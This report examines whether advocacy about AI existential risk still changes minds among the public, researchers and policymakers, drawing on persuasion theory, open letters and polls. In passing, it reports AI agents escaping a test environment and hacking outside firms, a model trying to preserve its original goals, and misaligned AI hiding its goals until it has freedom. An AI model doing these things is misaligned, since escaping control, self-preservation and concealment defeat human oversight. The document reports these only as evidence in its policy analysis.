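# Does persuading people about AI risk still work? Returns among the public, researchers and policymakers

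## The question, the audiences and the persuasion efforts so far

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Survey researchers use nearly the same wording, which Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, took from an earlier survey of AI researchers. People who worry about this outcome usually start from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, possibly in ways that stay hidden until the system has more freedom to act. They also worry about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems take over designing and training their successors and progress outruns human checks on it. They fear that this would lead to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and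 that nobody can stop.

Opinions differ widely on how dangerous AI is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to a September 2026 issue of the non-profit Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #81*). President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the people who warn of catastrophe have no standard argument and no single text that a critic could answer. Whether the warnings change anyone's mind is a separate question from whether they are correct.

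Advocates have been warning researchers, lawmakers and the public about AI risk for over a decade, and they now disagree about what more warning would achieve. In early 2025, Ruthenis wrote in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* that among AI researchers, US officials and people who argue about AI online, advocates have already convinced nearly everyone they ever will. Alfour, who designed a lobbying campaign for the group ControlAI, holds in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most lay people and policymakers have never heard the case. Ruthenis also thinks that the wider public knows little and recommends it as the next audience, so the two disagree mainly about lawmakers.

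Both wrote before September 2026. That month, the Center for AI Safety reported, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over extinction risk in a post that drew more than 170 million views. Either may have been right at the time but be out of date now. However, the view count includes some people several times, and someone who scrolled past the post learned at most that an insider is frightened.

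### From awareness to action

Awareness is having heard that advanced AI might be catastrophic, whether or not one agrees. Concern is believing that the risk is real enough to worry about. Salience is how high a person ranks the issue among other issues. Action is anything the person then does about it that takes effort or means giving something up, such as switching a vote or sponsoring a bill.

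A nurse called Dana who knows AI only as the chatbot that tidies up her emails is not yet aware of AI risk. A clip about Coxon's resignation would make her aware, but she may dismiss it as a company's way of advertising a powerful product. If she believes him, she would tell a pollster that AI worries her, but she might still vote on rent and her mother's hospital bills, with AI around fifteenth on her list. She would then have concern without salience. An AI-run attack that shut down her hospital's records could push the issue near the top. Even then, she would not act on it if the two candidates in her district held the same position on AI, or none.

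A member of Congress can stall at the same points for other reasons. He may never have heard that AI could cause extinction, because his staff file AI under data centers and deepfakes. After a briefing, he may doubt the idea because lobbyists warn him of some catastrophe every week. Or he may believe it, and tell an aide that it keeps him up at night, but go back to the farm bill because no constituent has ever written to him about superintelligence. Or he may make it his top priority but have only one vote of 435, sit on the wrong committee, and serve under leaders who will not schedule the bill. He can sign a public statement, which is easy and binds nobody, but sponsoring a law that his donors oppose would be a fuller form of action.

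Not everyone goes through the steps in order, either. Seven weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that legislators had suddenly noticed they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. These legislators act because the issue has become salient to voters, whatever they privately believe. So votes can't be inferred from a poll about concern, and a new law is weak evidence that anyone changed the minds of the lawmakers who passed it.

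An advocate can try to persuade Dana through direct argument or framing. Direct argument means giving people reasons or evidence meant to change what they believe about AI risk. For example, the advocate might tell her that AI agents at OpenAI had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios (2026) reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dana did not know that AI could do this, so her estimate of the danger may rise. Framing means changing which aspect of an issue people weigh most. If Dana already distrusts technology companies, the advocate can ask whether a handful of them should decide what world her children grow up in. The question adds no fact about AI but draws her attention to that distrust. In practice the two methods can overlap, since a message about jobs may also be the first news a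 listener gets that AI could do hers.

Whether either method is worth more money depends on its marginal return, which is what one more unit of effort achieves, rather than its average return so far. Suppose a campaign shows a film to 1,000 people who have never heard the case and convinces 100 of them. It then shows the film to the same people again and convinces 18 of the remaining 900. The persuasion rate (the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message convinces) has fallen from 10% to 2%. The average is 59 people per screening, but a third screening would probably convince fewer than 18. In another town, where nobody has seen the film, the first screening might convince 100 again.

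### Three audiences

Advocates have already approached researchers many times. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a LinkedIn tally of about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026, though not all of them do research, and universities employ many other researchers. Many researchers already hold an opinion on AI risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 conference presenters in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power.

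People at the leading AI companies earn their living from the technology they would have to slow down. Their employers also face what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described his own worries about loss of control. According to the Center for AI Safety, he has also said that OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He would probably learn little from another paper on the danger, but proof that competitors would slow down too might change what he does.

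Policymakers are far fewer. The US Congress has 535 voting members, and even with senior officials and the relevant state legislators, the audience is small enough to brief in person. Their knowledge of AI varies from office to office, and it is one of hundreds of issues they handle. They answer to voters, party leaders and donors, so a legislator who accepts the argument may still wait until it is politically safe to say so. Unlike researchers, they can pass a law that binds every company at once, which removes the penalty for slowing down alone. But they have to act jointly. Berkowitz reported that in September 2026 legislators were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session and do something about AI, which suggests how little a worried member can do without the leadership.

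The public includes hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have no professional reason to study the subject. They already know something about it, but their knowledge is patchy. One reader who replied to Ruthenis described workers whose bosses push AI tools on them that do not work, then blame them for the results. To these workers, anyone who talks about rapid AI progress sounds like the boss. They may dislike AI intensely and still dismiss the claim that it could become dangerously capable. Individual members of the public have almost no power over AI companies, but millions of them together have a good deal, mainly through the legislators they elect.

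For these reasons, nobody can compare efforts just by counting how many people each one persuades. A briefing that persuades one committee chair may achieve more than a video that persuades 10,000 viewers, or it may achieve nothing until the chair can point to 10,000 worried constituents.

### The main efforts since 2014

The first large persuasion efforts targeted researchers and well-read outsiders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and urged readers to work out how to control superintelligent systems before anyone built one. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, collected researchers' signatures for an open letter. The signatories supported more research on making AI robust and beneficial but did not ask anyone to slow down.

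In a March 2023 letter, the institute asked AI laboratories to halt the training of their most powerful systems for six months (Semafor, 2025, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*). One could accept the risk and still reject the request. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

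On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. The signatories didn't ask for a law or a pause, and they addressed nobody in particular. But in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called on industry and governments to confront the danger. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but no leader from Meta.

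*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out in September 2025. It argues that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on an international halt.

A month later, on October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), in a version dated the following March, listed supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, and Susan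 Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor. Members of the public could also sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories above 50,000. The statement was not addressed to anyone in particular, though only governments could impose such a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

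In the letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 28, 2026, employees of companies that build frontier models asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE (2026), in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them employees of such companies, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause.

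Some critics wanted the letter's wording to go further. Soares objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" framed AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he defended the drafters because leaving the nature of the threat vague let people sign without endorsing a particular view of it. That is a reasonable way to write a letter, but it means the signatures don't show how many employees believe in existential risk. By the LinkedIn tally, about one in ten Anthropic employees signed, compared with one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind.

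In early September, within six weeks of company employees asking Washington for help with slowing down, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing development. Their letter is on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Coxon resigned a few days later. He addressed the public on X and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), an AFP report.

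On September 12 Amodei published his essay asking for slower growth in capabilities and proposing three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law impedes agreement. Democratic governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting model training. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the proposal was either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that shut out smaller rivals.

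Alexander answers such suspicions by pointing out that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a follow-up essay from November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The essay also outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

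## What theories of persuasion predict as awareness grows

### The persuasion rate

By the time a new book or open letter about AI risk appears, earlier ones have already convinced part of its audience. A campaign that raises the convinced share of one town from 20% to 28% looks far better than a campaign that raises it from 70% to 73% in another. Yet each has won over a tenth of the people who still needed convincing. The persuasion rate puts the two on the same footing. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use it to compare studies of advertising, elections, fundraising and investing, and calculate it as

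f = [(y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C)] × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here f is the persuasion rate, T is a group that the campaign targets, and C is a comparison group that it does not target. For each group, y_T and y_C are the shares that end up convinced, and e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message. The share who would hold the belief with no message is y_0. Dividing by e_T − e_C corrects for people whom the campaign targeted but never reached, and dividing by 1 − y_0 corrects for people who would hold the belief anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow apply the formula to behavior such as voting, but it works for any yes-or-no outcome, including concern about AI.

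The formula above assumes that the convinced in each group are those who would have believed anyway, plus a fraction f of the others who got the message, so y = y_0 + e × f × (1 − y_0). Subtracting the comparison group's equation from the target group's and solving for f gives the formula. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point, but if 10% of the targeted voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

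Suppose a campaign about AI risk reaches a million people for $400,000 and has a persuasion rate of 10%, meaning it convinces 10% of the people who weren't already convinced. If 20% were already convinced, it wins over 80,000 of the other 800,000, at $5 each. If 70% were already convinced, it wins over 30,000 of the other 300,000, at about $13 each. The persuasion rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the campaign spends most of its money on people who already agree.

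A rate of 10% is plausible, though real rates vary a lot. Among the studies that DellaVigna and Gentzkow list, postcards urging people in New Haven to vote in 1998 had a rate of 1%, and door-to-door canvassing in the same election had a rate of about 16%. Newspaper endorsements of Al Gore in 2000 had a rate of 6.5% when readers would not have expected them, against 2% when they were predictable. An employee who quits an AI company in alarm may likewise persuade more people than a veteran campaigner, because the warning is less expected.

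DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate measures the average effect rather than the marginal one, so last year's 10% does not predict next year's rate. It also subtracts the people a message drives away from those it convinces. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of unconvinced people whom a message causes to act.

Growing awareness also makes persuasion harder to measure, because some of the comparison group has already heard the argument. For example, a film might persuade 10% of viewers who would otherwise be unconvinced, in a town where 20% would be convinced without any message. If everyone in the target group sees the film and nobody in the comparison group has met its argument, 28% of the target group will be convinced, compared with 20% of the comparison group. If half the comparison group has met an equally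 convincing version on social media, the comparison figure rises to 24%. The measured difference falls from 8 percentage points to 4, even though the film is just as persuasive. Researchers could correct for this if they knew e_C, the share of the comparison group already exposed, but few researchers know it after a post with 170 million views.

### Why the scale matters

Changes in percentage points can also be a misleading measure of how strong evidence is. A 10% chance of catastrophe is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that doubles those odds raises them to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The same evidence would raise a 50% estimate to 67% and a 90% estimate to 95%. The gains are 8, 17 and 5 points, although the evidence is equally strong each time. So a shrinking gain does not necessarily mean the arguments have become weaker.

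An experiment by a clothing retailer shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The retailer sent some customers 12 catalogs and others 17, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow report how many then bought something. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Customers | Bought after 12 catalogs | Bought after 17 | Gain | Persuasion rate | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent buyers | 33.9% | 36.7% | 2.8 points | 4.2% | 13% |
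| Frequent buyers | 66.8% | 69.1% | 2.3 points | 6.9% | 11% |

The extra catalogs had a larger effect on infrequent buyers when measured in percentage points, but a larger effect on frequent buyers when measured by the persuasion rate. The effects differed little when measured in odds. Anyone who claims that returns are falling therefore has to specify the scale.

Yes-or-no questions hide even more. Suppose a pollster counts people as concerned if they give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. A researcher starts at 1% and then meets four independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. The researcher's estimate rises to about 2%, 4%, 7% and then 14%. The poll result changes only after the fourth piece, so an advocate who watched only the poll might have given up after the third. Each piece of evidence has to be new, because hearing the same argument again is no reason to double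 the odds again.

### The case for falling returns

Even if a message stays equally persuasive to each person, a campaign gets fewer converts as the pool of unconvinced people shrinks. The persuasion rate may also fall, because the most receptive people leave the pool first. In a hypothetical example, a film is shown repeatedly to 1,000 people, half of them open-minded and half resistant. Each screening convinces 30% of the remaining open-minded people and 2% of the remaining resistant people. The first screening convinces 160 people, or 16%. By the tenth, about 437 people are left, nearly all of them resistant, and the film convinces about 3% of them, even though no individual has become harder to persuade.

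But growing awareness may also make people harder to persuade. Harris (2021), in *Effective Strategies for Changing Public Opinion*, a research review written for social movements, describes experiments on "inoculation", in which people who first see weak arguments for a position refuted then resist stronger arguments for it, including ones they have not met before. A programmer who has read a rebuttal of a poorly argued extinction scenario may be harder to persuade with a careful one. Harris also cites evidence that people who are more involved with an issue reject a wider range of messages about it.

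According to Huang (2020), earlier research on belief change assumed that listeners give a message less weight when it seems far from what they already believe. If so, the remaining skeptics would give less weight to the claim that AI will kill everyone than to the claim that it might cause a serious accident. Advocates of blunt warnings can answer that these warnings also ask for a larger change in belief, so they could still move people further even if heavily discounted.

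The best strategy depends on why the remaining audience is harder to persuade. If the receptive people have already been persuaded, an advocate loses nothing by starting early with an imperfect film. If failed attempts make people more resistant, a bad film loses people whom a better one might have convinced.

### The case for rising returns

Sociology offers a reason to expect the opposite. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number of others they must see acting before they join in. In his example, 100 people stand in a square where a riot may break out, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had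 a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join in.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people acting at one moment and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then the share acting at the next moment is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops where F(r) = r. Small differences between crowds can greatly change how many people end up acting. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. About four people end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13.

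Signing an open letter at an AI company works similarly, because the first signatory risks a career while the thousandth risks very little. An advocate who lowers one employee's threshold from 2 to 1 might set off hundreds of signatures, while another who lowers fifty employees' thresholds from 80 to 70 might see no result. Neither has necessarily changed what anyone believes about AI, since thresholds are about action. When Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, they may have been waiting for someone else to go first, or they may all have been reacting to the same events as Amodei.

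Real crowds are probably less fragile than the one in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when individuals behave a little randomly, the outcome depends less on the exact mix of thresholds. Someone who acts slightly before their threshold is reached can set off others who would otherwise not have acted.

Ruthenis applies a threshold model to protests about AI and thinks that PauseAI, the organizer, has started too early, because most people have no opinion about existential risk for a protest to bring into the open, and a tiny march might give them the impression that only cranks worry about it. One commenter said attendance at the San Francisco protests had stayed at 25 to 40, although protests had spread to more places. Another recalled campaigns against an American internet bill and a German railway station that seemed to begin with big crowds. Others answered that sudden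 mass protests usually draw on existing movements. Flat attendance could mean that more people would march if the crowd were already larger, or that only 40 people in the city want to march.

Seeing others agree can change beliefs as well as actions, an effect known as social proof. When it does, each person persuaded makes the next easier to persuade, at least until most people agree. The evidence Harris collects suggests the effect is modest. During the 2011 protests in Israel, people who thought the majority supported the movement were more likely to take part. But across many studies, people were only slightly more willing to voice an opinion when they believed most others shared it.

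Some AI governance researchers talk about a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so worried that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. An AI failure or even a book could bring one about. If these researchers are right, a campaign could go years without affecting policy and still make the moment come sooner. This makes the idea difficult to refute, because observers can't tell whether a campaign is working until the moment comes. Some audiences may never have such a moment, for example because AI advances too quickly for them to notice in time.

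### Fading attention

In the theories covered so far, everyone who joins stays. The economist Downs (1972) thought that public attention fades, and described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then dramatic events alarm the public and make people enthusiastic about solving the problem. Next, people realize what a solution would cost. Their interest gradually declines, and in the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention. Much of the decline comes from boredom, and the problem may still be as bad as ever.

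For AI, the stage of alarmed discovery might have come in September 2026. The third stage would begin when voters hear that slower AI development could mean a smaller pension or a later cure. Dana, the nurse, might keep believing that AI could escape human control but rank the subject fifteenth on her list again.

Timing would then matter more than the number of people convinced. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with government activity and found that organizations were most active on an issue when concern peaked or just afterward. A briefing for lawmakers might achieve more in those months than in several years of low concern, and a law passed then could outlast the concern that led to it.

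According to estimates that Harris cites, news coverage takes four to eight weeks to change which issues the public considers important. The link between coverage and public priorities disappears after eight to 26 weeks. In early December 2026, about twelve weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, it was too soon to tell whether a change in salience would last. Attention to AI might also not fade this way, because each new model or accident gives journalists a fresh story.

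Attitude changes also fade, and a textbook that Harris quotes estimates that one-third to two-thirds of a change remains four to six weeks after a single message. If half of the 80,000 converts in the earlier example revert, the campaign has paid $10 rather than $5 for each one who stays. However, the 40,000 who revert have shown that they can be persuaded. If a campaign keeps winning such people back, its returns could level off well above zero, though that spending would maintain support rather than increase it.

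### Argument and framing

Political scientists often model an attitude as

attitude = Σ (belief × weight)

Each belief is something a person thinks is true about the issue, scored by how strongly it counts for or against a proposal. Each weight is how much that belief matters to the person, and Σ means adding up the results. Arguments change what a person believes, while framing changes how much weight they give each belief.

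Suppose Dana is deciding whether to support slowing AI down. She barely believes that AI could escape human control (+2) and gives this a weight of 0.2. She expects AI to bring better treatments, which counts against slowing it (−6, weight 0.5). She also thinks that technology companies have too much power (+8, weight 0.3). Her attitude is the weighted sum, 0.4 − 3.0 + 2.4 = −0.2, so she is slightly opposed. If an argument raises her first belief from +2 to +6, her attitude becomes +0.6. If a speaker instead shifts 0.2 of the weight from treatments to corporate power without changing her beliefs, her attitude becomes +2.6.

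In the second case, Dana supports slowing AI even though she thinks a loss of control is no more likely than before. That may satisfy an advocate who needs her vote on one bill. But if a public laboratory she trusts later builds the same systems, she has no reason to object. Her support is also easy to undo, since a hospital's advertisement about new cancer drugs could shift the weight back.

The framing of a question can change survey answers a lot. In an example Harris takes from the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, 85% of respondents would let a hate group hold a rally when the question first mentioned free speech, but only 45% would when it first mentioned the risk of violence.

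Average effects are much smaller, and framing has no clear advantage over other kinds of communication. Two analyses that Harris cites imply correlations of about 0.15 and 0.25 for the framing of risky choices, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Reviews of advertising and of communication research in general found about 0.2. None of this research was about AI, and the studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough.

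The two methods can overlap. If a speaker talks about children's lives rather than productivity, a listener may conclude that the danger is larger than it seemed. The frame has then changed what the listener believes as well as how much weight they give to a consideration. An experiment that compares two texts and measures only support for a policy cannot separate these effects.

### Do informed audiences respond better to framing?

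In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, posted in February 2025, Ruthenis bases a strategy on the claim that people who know a lot about a subject resist direct argument but respond to framing, and that the reverse is true of people who know little. A failed argument also teaches the listener something about the subject, which makes the next attempt harder. Advocates should therefore expect the most from their first try.

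This is why Ruthenis would take direct arguments to the public rather than to researchers, officials and online debaters. Ruthenis thinks further papers and demonstrations would achieve almost nothing with these insiders, and suggests that advocates instead present today's AI methods to them as a loser's bet and promote more ambitious routes to power, such as enhancing human intelligence. But Ruthenis offers this reluctantly and expects most attempts to go badly.

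The claims about knowledge come from Harris's review, where they are weaker. Harris cites several works on direct argument, including a textbook's claim that a high level of knowledge "may reduce yielding to the message". For framing, Harris relies on a single experiment from 1997, in which Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and Rosalee Clawson found stronger framing effects among people who knew more about the arguments surrounding an issue. Harris concludes only that reframing might work where persuasion fails, and vice versa, not that further argument has no value.

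The 1997 result does fit the belief-and-weight model, because a frame can add weight only to a consideration the listener already has. Telling Dana that the real issue is recursive self-improvement will do nothing if she has never heard of it, whereas an AI researcher would know what the speaker meant.

Druckman (2001) notes that two other studies conflict with the 1997 experiment on whether political knowledge strengthens framing effects. Informed people may already have decided how much each consideration matters. They can also think of a rival frame themselves, and as Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out, anyone can reframe an issue in their own mind. Experts know even more than the well-informed citizens in most experiments, but Andrews, Clawson and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the Right Value*, still described them as understudied. The researchers expected experts to process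 frames actively, which could mean embracing a frame that fits their values or picking apart one that does not.

AI researchers also constantly hear competing frames, such as the race with China, cures for disease and corporate hype. In experiments published in 2007, Chong and Druckman found that competition changed the effects of framing but did not eliminate them. The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. Repeating one slogan is therefore unlikely to be enough to persuade researchers.

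John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) partly supports Ruthenis's view of direct argument. In Zaller's model, people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Inattentive people seldom receive it. Highly attentive people do, but they also notice when it conflicts with their political commitments and reject it. People in the middle often change their minds the most. By this account experts are hard to persuade, but so are people who never follow the news, whom Ruthenis hopes to reach. The model also suggests that experts mainly resist messages that conflict with their commitments, so a researcher without a strong stake might still listen.

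Coppock (2019) disagrees more fundamentally. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, he argues that everyone who receives persuasive information changes their view in the same direction and by about the same amount. After a presentation, skeptics would still be more skeptical than believers, but both groups would have changed their views. Someone who counts only conversions could wrongly conclude that the skeptics hadn't changed theirs. But Coppock's claim is about responses to information, and a person who hears a familiar argument again may not be getting any new information.

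One reply to Ruthenis makes a similar point about AI researchers, saying that they revise their opinions all the time. The demonstrations available in early 2025 differed from the real danger in several ways. In one well-known experiment, a model made only weak attempts to preserve its original goals, and the researchers had carefully designed the prompts to elicit them. A skeptic could reasonably wait for better evidence. If many researchers were doing that, incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents might persuade them when another essay would not.

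Ruthenis also named Musk among the officials whose minds were made up. Nineteen months later Musk, by then out of government, endorsed a call to slow AI down. His endorsement shows that a supposedly closed audience can become useful again, though it doesn't prove that he changed his mind. Ruthenis's advice to seek out people who have not heard the case is better supported, since more of them are left to convince. The idea that experts need framing rather than evidence has much less support.

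### Observations that would separate the theories

A poll that shows smaller gains each year fits nearly all of these theories. A better test would give the same presentation to people who have never heard the case and people who have heard it but weren't convinced, then ask both groups for a probability rather than a yes or no. Coppock would expect similar shifts in both groups if the information is new to both, while Ruthenis would expect the second group to barely move. Kestin and Soares's survey of a Harvard audience comes close to this test because it compares attendees by prior familiarity, although people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to the case.

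To test whether failed attempts make people harder to persuade later, researchers could show a weak film to a random half of an audience and then a strong film to everyone. If the people who saw both end up less convinced than those who saw only the strong one, the weak film did harm. If they end up equally or more convinced, advocates can experiment without worrying about this effect. With audiences who know the case well, researchers could compare a repeat of a familiar argument with a report of a new incident. If people responded only to the incident, that would mean they needed new evidence, and that advocates should spend money on producing it.

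Threshold models predict changes in action without changes in belief. An experimenter could tell a random half of a company's staff how many colleagues had privately agreed to sign a letter. If more of that half signed than of the other half, but their estimates of the risk stayed the same, the extra signers had probably been waiting for others to join. A similar test could be run with lawmakers. ControlAI's claim that its support is accelerating might reflect a cascade, but it might also reflect better briefings or more alarming news. Mentioning earlier supporters to a random selection of offices would help to distinguish these explanations.

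To test the issue-attention cycle, pollsters need to ask the same people repeatedly, over at least six months, how likely a catastrophe is and how AI ranks among the country's problems. Downs's account would fit if people ranked AI lower while their estimates of the risk held steady. If both fell, people would have changed their minds about the risk rather than just lost interest.

To test Ruthenis's claim about framing, researchers would have to compare informed and uninformed people who hear either a direct argument or a frame. If the claim is right, the argument should have more effect on the uninformed and the frame more effect on the informed. Researchers would have to measure people's beliefs separately from the weight they give each belief, to tell whether the frame had changed the weights rather than the beliefs. They should also have some participants hear an opposing frame a week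 later, as people would outside the laboratory, and check how much of the effect is left.

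## Repeated surveys of the public

National polls that repeat the same question can show how far opinion has moved, but they can't test an argument the way an experiment can, because pollsters don't decide who hears it. Such comparable data is rare for AI, according to Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, because most surveys cover a single point in time. The series that exist are mainly American, and Americans are not typical. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, while people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry.

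### What people have heard and what they know

More Americans now consider themselves knowledgeable about AI, and more use it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Neither figure measures awareness of catastrophic risk.

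A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20, 2026, comes closer. In it, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People may overstate how closely they follow the news, and a headline about a slowdown might not mention extinction. Still, Alfour's view that most lay people have never heard the case became harder to defend that month.

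People can also follow the news about AI without understanding the argument for existential risk, which usually depends on AI becoming more capable than people. In October 2025, 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central (2025) reported from a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Most respondents to the same survey expected AI to destroy humanity one day, so more than one in ten must have given both answers. The two beliefs are compatible, because a machine less intelligent than its users could still help them start a war, but someone who holds both has not accepted the argument about superintelligence. Gallup's respondents also still rated AI below people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys, such as driving and giving medical advice, although the share who did so fell for most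 tasks.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose people using AI, and 33% chose autonomous agents. Much of the public's fear is therefore about misuse, and the argument about misaligned systems may still be new to many people who already tell pollsters they are worried. A poll would count them as already persuaded, but they could still learn something from hearing that argument directly.

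People who say they know more about AI also worry more. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. They may have become worried by learning about AI, or read about it because they were already worried. Either way, lay people who consider themselves well informed do not seem closed to the idea, though they know far less than the researchers Ruthenis had in mind.

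### Concern since 2021

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest survey, which covered 3,488 adults and ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. The table lists the share who were more concerned than excited, with the party breakdown from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

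| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and leaners | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and leaners | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Overall concern jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It stayed level because Republicans' concern fell by 10 points after 2023 while Democrats' rose by 10. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern also kept rising among adults under 30, and in 2026 a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time. Among older people, most of the rise came in the first two years.

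YouGov asks people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, and a person can be more concerned than excited because of deepfakes or homework. In April 2023, YouGov surveyed 20,810 adults and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about extinction (YouGov, 2023). In November, it found 43% among 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). The figure fell to 36% in late 2024 and was 37% in March 2025. By June 2025 it was back at 43%, in a survey of 1,112 people (YouGov, 2025). The 6-point rise between March and June is only slightly more than chance could produce between two surveys of this size.

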